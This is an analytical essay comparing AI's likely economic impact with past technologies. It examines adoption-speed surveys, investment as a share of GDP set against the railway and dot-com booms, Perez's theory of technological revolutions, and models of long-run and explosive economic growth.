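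The evidence on AI research itself is harder to interpret. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* collected statements from early 2026. Anthropic's model, Claude, was reportedly writing 70 to 90 percent of the code used to develop the company's future models. OpenAI said a new model had helped build itself. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called self-improvement in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon". In February, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI.

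Even if AI writes a large share of the code, research may speed up only modestly. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 60 percent remains, so research goes 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. To make research ten times faster, AI must also eliminate five-sixths of the time spent choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

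Demonstrations of single projects need similar care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had written an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check how much the agents had copied from existing systems. But they considered the project part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

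Both camps would change their minds if AI began to improve itself without people. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives. He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, as a possible one. He added that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Allowing for a discontinuity makes the framework more reasonable but harder to refute, since anyone who sees fast change can call it the discontinuity. Makrehchi offers a usable test, which is whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment *without human oversight*. The laboratories' statements from early 2026 described systems that met only the first half of this test, because people still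 directed them.

People still disagree about how long the rebuilding takes, and AI's success in mathematics does little to settle the question. The clearest sign of faster rebuilding would be new firms, designed around AI from the start, taking business from older ones within two or three years. Electricity is a benchmark for slow rebuilding. Devine found that some old plants used an electric motor to drive their line shafts until the 1960s. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical work, such as cutting hair and soothing toddlers, which better software alone changes little.

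### Tooze's objection to familiar stories

Tooze doubts the whole practice of looking for a precedent. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), dated 3 October, he describes how uncertain people turn to history and arrive at a story with a comforting end that they leave unspoken: fascism lost, or the nuclear arms race stayed under control. People talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and he thinks they would not invoke their stories so lightly if the endings were truly nightmarish. In his view, this habit makes us overlook what is new. "We may be in a radically new script," he writes, or at least in a combination nobody has seen before.

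Examples are easy to find. Schlott's (2026) commentary for the Cato Institute, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary, But History Reminds Us...*, takes the reassuring view that technology improves people's lives. That is largely true over two centuries, but it was not true for a Manchester weaver in 1840, who could not expect to live long enough to see average living standards recover.

But comparisons aren't always comforting. Shumer chose the last weeks before the pandemic to alarm people, and *We Must Act Now*, which economists signed, used the Industrial Revolution as a reason to prepare. Tooze offers no count to support his view that the effect is comforting "more often than not". His case against the Manhattan Project analogy carefully lists the differences, as Neustadt and May recommend, so it is better evidence against careless comparison than against comparison itself. One could meet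 his objection by requiring the third step to cover what happened to the people who did worst and what a bad outcome would have looked like.

A second comparison also helps identify what is new about AI. Tooze stresses that private investors are financing a technology with enormous public consequences. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, so it offers no precedent for that, but Britain's railways do. Private shareholders built them, and by 1855 the capital invested in them equalled 30 percent of the country's yearly output, according to Crafts. Unlike the bomb, however, the railways carried no risk of destroying civilisation. No known historical case combines private investment with that risk, so the comparisons in this group are of little use for predicting how investors behave when a profitable technology may also be catastrophic.

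Tooze makes no rival forecast of AI's economic effects. In *What times are these*, he writes that the range of possible answers is "spectacular" and that no one knows which is right. The electricity table is consistent with that, since varying a single comparison produces dates from 2026 to 2062.

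## Comparing the speed of adoption and investment

The claim about pace is the easiest of the four to check, because people have been counting the users of new technologies for decades. But the result depends on the starting date chosen for each technology, which could be its invention, its first sale or its first mass-market product. It also depends on how much use makes someone a user, since a person who tried a chatbot once and a person who works with one all day can both count. Finally, it depends on the place and on whether the population counted is adults, workers, firms or some other group.

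### A survey modelled on one from 1984

In October 1984 the US government added a question to its monthly labour survey: "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) copied this wording to measure the use of generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The survey gave ChatGPT as an example. In August and November 2024, it asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI for their job and, separately, whether they used it outside their job.

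The study found that 39.6 percent of people used AI at work or elsewhere, and 26.5 percent of workers used it for their job. It counted the years since each technology's first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI and the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers. For the internet, the study chose April 1995, when the US government closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic.

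At work, AI and computers had similar adoption rates. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25 percent of workers used a computer. Outside work, AI adoption was much higher, with 34 percent of people using it after two years, compared with 5 percent for computers after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a St. Louis Fed blog post on the first round of results, reports that AI reached roughly 40 percent of people in two years, the internet in about five and the PC in about twelve.

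People who join online survey panels may be unusually keen on technology. To check for this, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent some months later, so any bias is probably small.

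The tie between AI and the PC at work is less certain than AI's lead outside work. The 1984 question covered every kind of computer, including terminals wired to mainframes that offices had bought long before 1981, which makes the PC's adoption look faster than it was. The 1981 starting date is also disputable, because three popular home computers went on sale in 1977. If the count starts then, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers. Bick and colleagues say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They have also revised their results. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in *Management Science* in 2026, puts overall use in late 2024 at 45 percent and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work as well.

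### From 62 percent to 2 percent

Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated their survey every quarter, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows that overall use rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), shows that 45.2 percent of employed adults use it on the job. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds stricter measures from the same survey. The best recent figure for daily use comes from a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

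| Threshold, United States, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for work | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work last week | 39.2% |
| Employees who use AI at work every day (Gallup) | 13% |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% |
| Work hours that people say it saved | 2.2% |

An enthusiast can accurately quote 62 percent and a sceptic 6 percent from the same survey, depending on how much use counts as adoption. The old government surveys on the PC and the internet recorded only whether people used them, so the finding that AI has spread faster applies only to the loosest threshold, any use at all. Office workers who used a computer in 1984 may have used it for much more of the day than AI users now use AI.

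More workers are using AI, and those who use it are using it for more of their work hours. The share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew by 39 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the share of work hours involving AI grew by 54 percent, from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If the share of hours kept growing at that rate, it would reach half by the mid-2030s. Projecting that far ahead is risky, but it gives a rough idea of how long heavy use could take to develop, even while the number of users grows quickly.

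AI use is also spread thinly across many kinds of work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But at least half of the people doing a given job task used AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks.

### Counting firms, and counting in Europe

Surveys of firms give much lower figures for AI adoption than surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. TechInformed reported that a third survey, of executives, implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

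Differences in firm size could explain most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. If nine firms have five employees each, a tenth has 160, and only the largest adopts AI, then 10 percent of firms have adopted it but 78 percent of employees work for an adopter. The 41 percent figure can differ from both because some people at adopting firms never use AI, while others use it at firms that have no policy on it.

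Measured adoption also depends on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve staff note (2026). A company that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Treating both sets of answers as a single trend would therefore overstate growth. Under the old question alone, reported use still grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

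The same problem once made surveys of firms show more AI use in Europe than in the United States, although surveys of workers show the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this to the main European survey, which had always asked about uses such as marketing. The American lead among workers seems to be real. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between the United States and Europe, and among European countries, which it links partly to whether employers encourage their staff to use AI. Claims about how fast AI spread are usually based on the United States, so they may not apply elsewhere.

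### AI and the internet from different starting dates

As an example, the table below compares how long AI and the internet took to reach 60 percent of Americans. AI passed that level in the spring of 2026. The internet reached it about seven years after April 1995, so in 2002. Only the starting event changes from row to row.

| Clock starts with | AI | Internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | ChatGPT, November 2022: 3.5 years | Commercial traffic, April 1995: 7 years | AI twice as fast |
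| Public release of the underlying design | Transformer, June 2017: 8.9 years | World Wide Web, August 1991: 10.7 years | AI 1.2 times as fast |
| First working ancestor | Perceptron, July 1958: 68 years | US Defense Department network, October 1969: 32.5 years | Internet twice as fast |

AI's lead shrinks from 3.5 years to less than two when counting starts with the design, and the ranking reverses when it starts with the ancestor. The first row is the fairest measure of diffusion, because nobody could adopt a chatbot before companies offered one. The second measures how quickly engineers and companies turned a method into something most people use, which is closer to what many people mean by the speed of a technology. The third is hard to defend, because the perceptron is much less closely related to ChatGPT than the 1969 network is to the internet.

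Mixing the rows is the worst mistake. Counting AI from ChatGPT and the internet from 1969 would make AI look nine times as fast.

The choice of threshold makes a smaller difference. AI took two years to reach 40 percent of people and the internet took five, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 2. The populations also differ slightly, because the longer internet series includes children and pensioners and the AI survey does not. But that series is close to one for ages 18 to 64 where the two overlap, so the difference in population can't explain a lead of several years.

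### Two centuries of faster arrival

New technologies have been spreading faster for a long time, so a lead over the internet is less surprising than it sounds. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. If the transformer counts as the invention, language models became available to the public in about five and a half years, roughly an eighth of that average. However, the average includes many poor countries and many old technologies, so a recent technology in a rich country should have a much shorter delay.

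The lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, not how widely people use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries have been closing the gap with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but the gap in how widely people then use them has grown. Steam and motor ships spread in Indonesia 131 years later than in Britain, while computers spread in Vietnam only 11 years later than in America. Yet incomes did not converge in the same way, and Comin and Mestieri think the difference in how widely people use technologies helps explain why.

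Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the standard S-curve doesn't fit when they measure how intensively people use a technology. The S-curve has a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau once nearly everybody has the technology. But a household that already has electricity can go on using more of it for decades as it buys a refrigerator, a washing machine and an air conditioner. AI use per person could likewise keep rising long after the share of people using it levels off.

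These studies imply a harder test of the claim about pace than comparing AI with the PC. Newer technologies usually spread faster than older ones, so AI would have to spread faster than this trend predicts, as well as faster than its predecessors. Nobody has published a good estimate of how fast the trend predicts a technology launched in 2022 would spread. AI has a lead of several years over the internet but launched 27 years later, so its lead could be slightly above the trend or in line with it.

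### Using networks that others built

One objection to all these comparisons is that AI was easier to start using. Edison's customers had to wait for a cable to reach their street. The first PC buyers paid $1,565 or more for an IBM machine, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free, and anyone with a phone could use it on the day it came out. Bick and colleagues warn that similar adoption rates for the PC and AI at work don't imply similar benefits. A person may try a free website expecting almost nothing from it, but would expect a substantial benefit before spending $1,565.

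The reply is that existing infrastructure is another reason to expect AI's effects sooner, even if that infrastructure, rather than AI itself, explains the fast adoption. Phones, data links and cloud computing are already in place, so a company that improves its model can send the improvement to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Electricity companies had no such way to improve their customers' motors.

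Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. The objection undermines inferring a large total effect from fast adoption, since a free and easy product can spread quickly while mattering little, as Pokémon Go did. The reply supports the claim about pace, but it covers only access. Phones and networks don't speed up the kind of rebuilding that delayed electricity's effects. AI also requires infrastructure of its own. The models run in data centres full of specialised chips, which need so much power that the companies are paying for generating capacity too.

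### Spending as a share of the economy

The building has become one of the largest private investment booms on record. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from their filings and forecasts. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and in June the five companies were on course for $755 billion in 2026. As shares of US gross domestic product (GDP), the last two are

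381 / 30,500 = 1.2 percent in 2025

755 / 31,500 = 2.4 percent in 2026

Planned spending has risen since then. In the spring, the four largest companies expected to spend up to $725 billion, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). By October, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Adding Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to nearly 2.6 percent of GDP.

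These shares overstate American investment in AI in two ways. First, they compare the companies' worldwide spending with US GDP alone. The $755 billion is only 0.6 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Second, they include spending on things other than AI, such as warehouses and offices. The companies were already spending $155 billion a year before the boom. If that whole amount is treated as unrelated to AI, $600 billion remains for 2026, or 1.9 percent of US GDP. However, the five-company total also leaves out AI investment by smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, which added about $38 billion in 2025.

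Figures for earlier booms also have problems of definition. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives British railway investment and GDP for every year from 1830 to 1860. *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, 2017) covers American railways before the Civil War, but counts net investment, which excludes spending to replace what wore out. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, by the financial historian Ahamed (2026), has figures for later American railways and for information technology in the 1990s. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate for telecommunications, and Wachter and Wachter give another without a source.

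| Boom | Peak share of national GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| US railways, early 1870s | nearly 5% | Ahamed |
| US information technology, around 2000 | nearly 5%, up from 3% in 1995 | Ahamed |
| US railways, 1854 (net) | 2.6% | Pereira and colleagues |
| US telecommunications, around 2000 | 1% to 1.5% | Advisor Perspectives; Wachter and Wachter |
| AI, five companies, 2026 (forecast in June) | 2.4% | Wachter and Wachter |

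AI spending has passed that of the telecommunications boom on either estimate. It has not passed that of the wider technology boom of the same years, when banks, shops and factories were also buying computers and software. In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives judged the rise in technology spending in the 1990s to be much bigger than the rise due to AI. A year later, the gap had nearly closed. The five companies' spending had risen by 1.8 percentage points of GDP in four years, compared with almost two points in five years for information technology spending in the earlier boom.

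"As big as the railways" could mean almost any share of GDP from 2.6 to 7.3 percent, so the yearly figures are more useful than the peaks. British railway investment was 1.0 percent of GDP in 1844, 2.4 percent in 1845, 5.2 percent in 1846 and 7.3 percent in 1847. AI spending was 0.8 percent in 2024, 1.2 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026, so it has reached the British level of 1845, but more slowly. Wachter and Wachter estimate 3.4 percent for 2027, which would still be well below the British level of 1846.

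Railway investment also bought more that lasted. An embankment built in 1847 may still carry trains, but AI companies replace their chips after several years. To leave behind as much lasting infrastructure as the railways did, AI companies would have to invest a larger share of GDP or keep investing for longer.

Wachter and Wachter treat the spending as evidence for the claim about size. They reason that spending this much would risk bankruptcy unless profits rose in proportion, so the companies must expect such a rise. In their model, the investment planned up to 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. This is an ingenious way to infer what well-informed people believe when their own money is at stake, but it works only if they are thinking clearly. Investors in the largest boom in the table are a famous example of people who failed to do so.

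### The Railway Mania

British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would change the country, but most of them lost money. Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only eight in 1850. Private individuals paid for nearly all of the construction. Among them were the Brontë sisters, and Emily read every paragraph and advertisement about railways in the newspapers. At the end of 1849, Charlotte wrote that their shares, originally £50, had once reached £120 and were now worth £20.

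Odlyzko's figures show how a useful network could be a poor investment. Between 1845 and 1850, the railways in service grew from 2,441 to 6,621 miles, and their revenue doubled from £6.1 million to £12.7 million. But revenue per mile fell by 23 percent, because the new lines served quieter routes or competed with existing ones. In 1850 the railways' total revenue, before paying for coal or wages, was only 5.2 percent of the capital that investors had put in. In 1855 *The Economist* admired the railways' engineering but concluded that "commercially, they are great failures".

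Passengers and manufacturers did much better than shareholders. Revenue doubled again by 1860, to £26.4 million, as people found more uses for the lines. Crafts estimates that railways also supplied most of steam's productivity gains at their peak. Shareholders had paid for those gains a few years earlier and received little of them. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence against the claim about the size of AI's impact.

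Odlyzko argues that investors could have known better, since reliable figures already showed that there would not be enough traffic. They ignored the figures partly because of their experience of an earlier mania. In *This time is different* (2010), he describes the British railway boom of the 1830s as wildly speculative and yet profitable. Share prices fell in 1837 and the sceptics seemed right, but within a few years many of the lines were doing well, so people listened less to the next generation of sceptics. Investment in that first boom peaked at 2.0 percent of GDP in 1839, close to AI's share in 2026, so a boom of this size can end well.

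The American railway boom shows how a financial crash can slow a technology. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for a second line across the continent but had raised only $14 million by early 1873. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, and on 18 September his bank closed. Within two years, a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest. Ahamed reckons that the crash set the network back by about five years, after which building resumed. He sees a similar weakness developing in AI, because companies that used to pay for data centres from their profits have started to borrow. A five-year setback could easily make the claim about AI's pace false, even though it would not change AI's eventual size.

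### Perez's turning point

The Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from episodes like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions: mechanised cotton (beginning in 1771), steam railways (1829), steel and electricity (1875), the mass-produced car (1908) and the microprocessor (1971). Each has an *installation* period, when speculators invest heavily in the new technology and build more than anyone can yet use, and a *deployment* period, when established producers take over and the technology spreads through ordinary life. Perez calls the time between the two periods the "turning point". It starts with a crash, such as those of 1847, 1929 and 2000, and lasts until governments and firms have changed their rules enough for deployment to begin.

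In Perez's theory, a turning point comes halfway through a revolution and may take years of recession and political conflict. Anyone who says AI is near its turning point in this sense is predicting a crash. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm, makes this prediction, placing AI near the end of the "frenzy" that precedes a crash.

The theory describes the Railway Mania well and explains why a crash and lasting gains so often go together, but it is weak on timing. The five revolutions begin 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, so the sixth could begin at any time from 2004 to 2034 and still fit the pattern. A technology can also go through several booms and crashes. Ahamed counts three booms and busts in American railway building between 1869 and 1896, and Odlyzko counts three railway manias in Britain. An observer in 1873 would have had good reason to think that the turning point had come, but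 two more crashes followed.

The economists Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak raised a more basic objection to earlier theories of this kind in *Technological Innovation and Long Waves* (1984). They argued that anyone who proposes a repeating cycle has to explain what causes it, what sets its length and why it must recur. Five cases, with dates chosen by someone who knew how each one ended, do little to establish any of this. Investors also apply the scheme very loosely. Alhambra Partners lists cryptocurrency among the technologies that have already been through it, though it is hard to find a period when cryptocurrency was in cheap, universal and productive use.

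Perez disagrees with those who use her theory to predict an AI crash. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she treats AI as a new stage of the information revolution that began in 1971 rather than a separate revolution. That revolution had its first major crash in 2000. By her count, a collapse of AI shares in 2027 would be a late setback in a revolution more than fifty years old.

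## Looking for a break in long-run economic growth

If AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did, economic growth should at some point speed up and stay faster, a change called a *trend break*. Perez identified her five revolutions from the history of inventions and financial crashes. Looking for a trend break is a stricter test, because the change has to appear in figures for output, wages or productivity. Even the Industrial Revolution looks gradual in those figures, and economic historians still disagree about when growth began and how sharply it rose.

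### How sudden the Industrial Revolution was

Britain had no national accounts in 1800, so historians have had to estimate its output from the records of separate industries. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per head grew 1.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, about three times as fast as in the previous forty years. In the early 1980s Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts argued that such estimates gave too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast and left good records. Older indexes had in effect used cotton to represent trades that left few records.

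Suppose cotton makes up 10 percent of industry and grows 7 percent a year, while the rest grows 1 percent. Industry then grows 1.6 percent a year, but an index that gives cotton a weight of 30 percent would show 2.8 percent. After correcting the weights, Crafts estimated that income per head grew only about 0.5 percent a year between 1800 and 1830.

The revision also moved growth back in time. If Britain grew more slowly after 1760 than historians had thought, it must already have been richer in 1760, so it must have started growing earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for that start in English wages and population since 1250. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. In logarithms,

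wage = constant + productivity − α × labour

where α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death of 1348 gave them a way to estimate α, because plague killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to technology. Any change in wages that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity. By 1630 wages and population were both back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had not grown in between. After that, both began to rise together.

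They estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 (with a 95 percent range of 1 to 4), and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860 (3 to 8). Growth therefore began almost two centuries before Watt's engine came into use, at a rate of about 10 percent in fifty years, which few people would have noticed in their own lifetimes.

The size of the later speed-up depends on how one treats land. Coal and steam made land less important, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. They attribute much of the period's growth to that change rather than to higher productivity. If they hold α constant, their estimate of nineteenth-century productivity growth more than triples, to 16 percent per decade. They also estimate the date of the first break from the data but set the second at 1810 themselves. The same wage records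 can therefore show either a mild break or a sharp one, and an AI break of similar size might be just as ambiguous.

### Growth that speeds itself up

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that the Industrial Revolution was part of a much older acceleration. Using population estimates going back to one million BC, he found that population had grown faster when it was larger. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, which everyone can use without using them up. Until recently, better techniques mostly increased the population instead of making each person richer, and the extra people had further ideas.

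Kremer also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from each other. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The sample is only five cases, but it supports the explanation and doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates.

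The general form of this *hyperbolic growth* is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output or population, t is time, a sets the overall speed and b measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as Y rises.

If b is positive, the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. Under this equation, Y^(−b) falls by the same amount, ab, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, which is possible only if Y is infinite. The time left until then is 1/(bg), where g is the current growth rate. With b at 0.55 and growth of 4 percent a year, that is about 45 years.

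The value 0.55 comes from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), which added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. At this value, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and then 6. Output would double infinitely many times before about 2060. The median date in Roodman's full model is 2047, which is earlier because the model's predicted growth rate for an economy of this size is higher than the actual rate.

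The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had made a similar calculation for population in 1960. They jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. A little over eight billion people are alive, and the population is growing less than half as fast as in 1968, when its growth rate peaked.

In Roodman's model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the model is correct, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows that its predictions have repeatedly missed. When Roodman fitted the model only to data from before each date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicted. At 3 percent a year, world output will next double in the early 2040s, about a decade later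 than the rule above implies.

The loop first broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people with ideas. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to explain why growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years after accelerating for millennia. Other limits would keep output from becoming infinite anyway. New ideas take time to spread, and in one of Roodman's simulations the growing economy exhausts its natural resources and collapses.

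### Growth in separate phases

The economist Robin Hanson fits the same history with a few exponential phases separated by breaks. In his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), world output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The actual economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. He explains the difference by saying that the change to industry was still under way.

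The economy grew 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another phase sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls such results "fantastic", but argues that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

The precision is misleading because it comes from two transitions and a comparison with the evolution of animal brains. A second version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The timing of the next phase is even less certain. If the industrial phase had lasted through as much growth as the earlier phases, the next one would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions put it in 2067, 2075 or 2120.

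### How far to trust the early data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) objects that nobody knows how fast the ancient economy grew. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come, as far as Garfinkel could tell, from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Many of the other figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had pulled numbers "out of the sky", though "not often".

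An error in a single population estimate can make a slowdown in growth look like an acceleration. The usual estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rose from 0.04 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.06 percent a year between then and 1500. If the true number in AD 1 was 255 million, 50 percent higher, growth instead fell from 0.04 to 0.03 percent. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disputed much of Garfinkel's essay, agreed that an error of this size was plausible and would remove one of the main pieces of evidence for a continuous acceleration.

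Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration. Christiano replies that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better data, and that a model with three separate phases fits well partly because it has more numbers to adjust. In his own reply, Roodman points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether b equals 1, as Kremer thought, although any b above zero leads to explosive growth. But he concedes that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

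These readings differ on whether to expect another break. If growth is hyperbolic, the steady growth of the last 150 years is the exception, and a technology that restores the missing feedback loop should restart the acceleration. AI could do this by supplying researchers and workers that companies can build. If history comes in phases, another break is possible but needs a new way of growing, and growth statistics would barely change until the new sector was large. An automated sector that makes up 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth. Seven years later, if nothing slowed it, it would make up about a tenth of output and add about ten points to growth, and after ten years it would be roughly as large as the rest of the economy. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, past growth gives little reason to expect another break. The data can't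 show which reading is right, so the case for an AI break depends mostly on whether AI would restart the feedback loop.

### What economic models predict for AI

Roodman illustrates the feedback with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills produce twice the output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each of the four rises from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. In the real world the number of workers stopped responding to output, but AI that could do any job would be a kind of worker that the economy could produce.

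On this reasoning, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that standard growth models generally predict growth about ten times as fast as today's once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that governments might restrict AI enough to prevent such growth. Those restrictions would not show that the models were wrong.

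The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the predictions of such models are too sensitive to a single number. Once labour drops out, output depends on capital raised to some power. If that power is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in a finite time. This is a good objection to forecasts of infinite output, but a weak one to forecasts for the next few decades. With a power of 0.9, each doubling of capital cuts the growth rate by about 7 percent, so an economy growing 30 percent a year would still be growing 15 percent a year after ten doublings, when it had a thousand times as much capital.

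Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can hold back the whole economy, no matter how good machines get at the others. In the simplest case, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. If AI makes a share *s* of the work free and the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. The same formula gave the limit on how much automatic coding could speed up AI research.

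Automating half of all tasks at no cost would therefore only double output. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, which is huge by historical standards but far from explosive. Automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output tenfold, and automating 99 percent would raise it a hundredfold. The gains are larger if people can replace some expensive things with cheap ones. The bottleneck argument thus implies a low limit on the gains from partial automation, but no limit on the gains from full automation. Disagreements about explosive growth are often about the last tenth of tasks, many of which are physical.

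The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. In 2024 he estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over the decade. The method is reasonable, but his estimate of the savings came from experiments with much weaker AI than the systems that now do long programming jobs. If AI affected half of all tasks, firms automated half of those, and their cost fell by 30 percent, the result would be 7.5 percent over the decade, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

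### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which builds on a 2015 working paper, proposes a way to check which kind of economy we are in. It defines an economic singularity as the point where growth passes 20 percent a year. The central question is how easily computing can replace other inputs, since most goods still need labour, energy and materials. If computing replaces them easily, growth will rise, perhaps extremely fast. If it doesn't, even free computing will eventually make no difference to growth.

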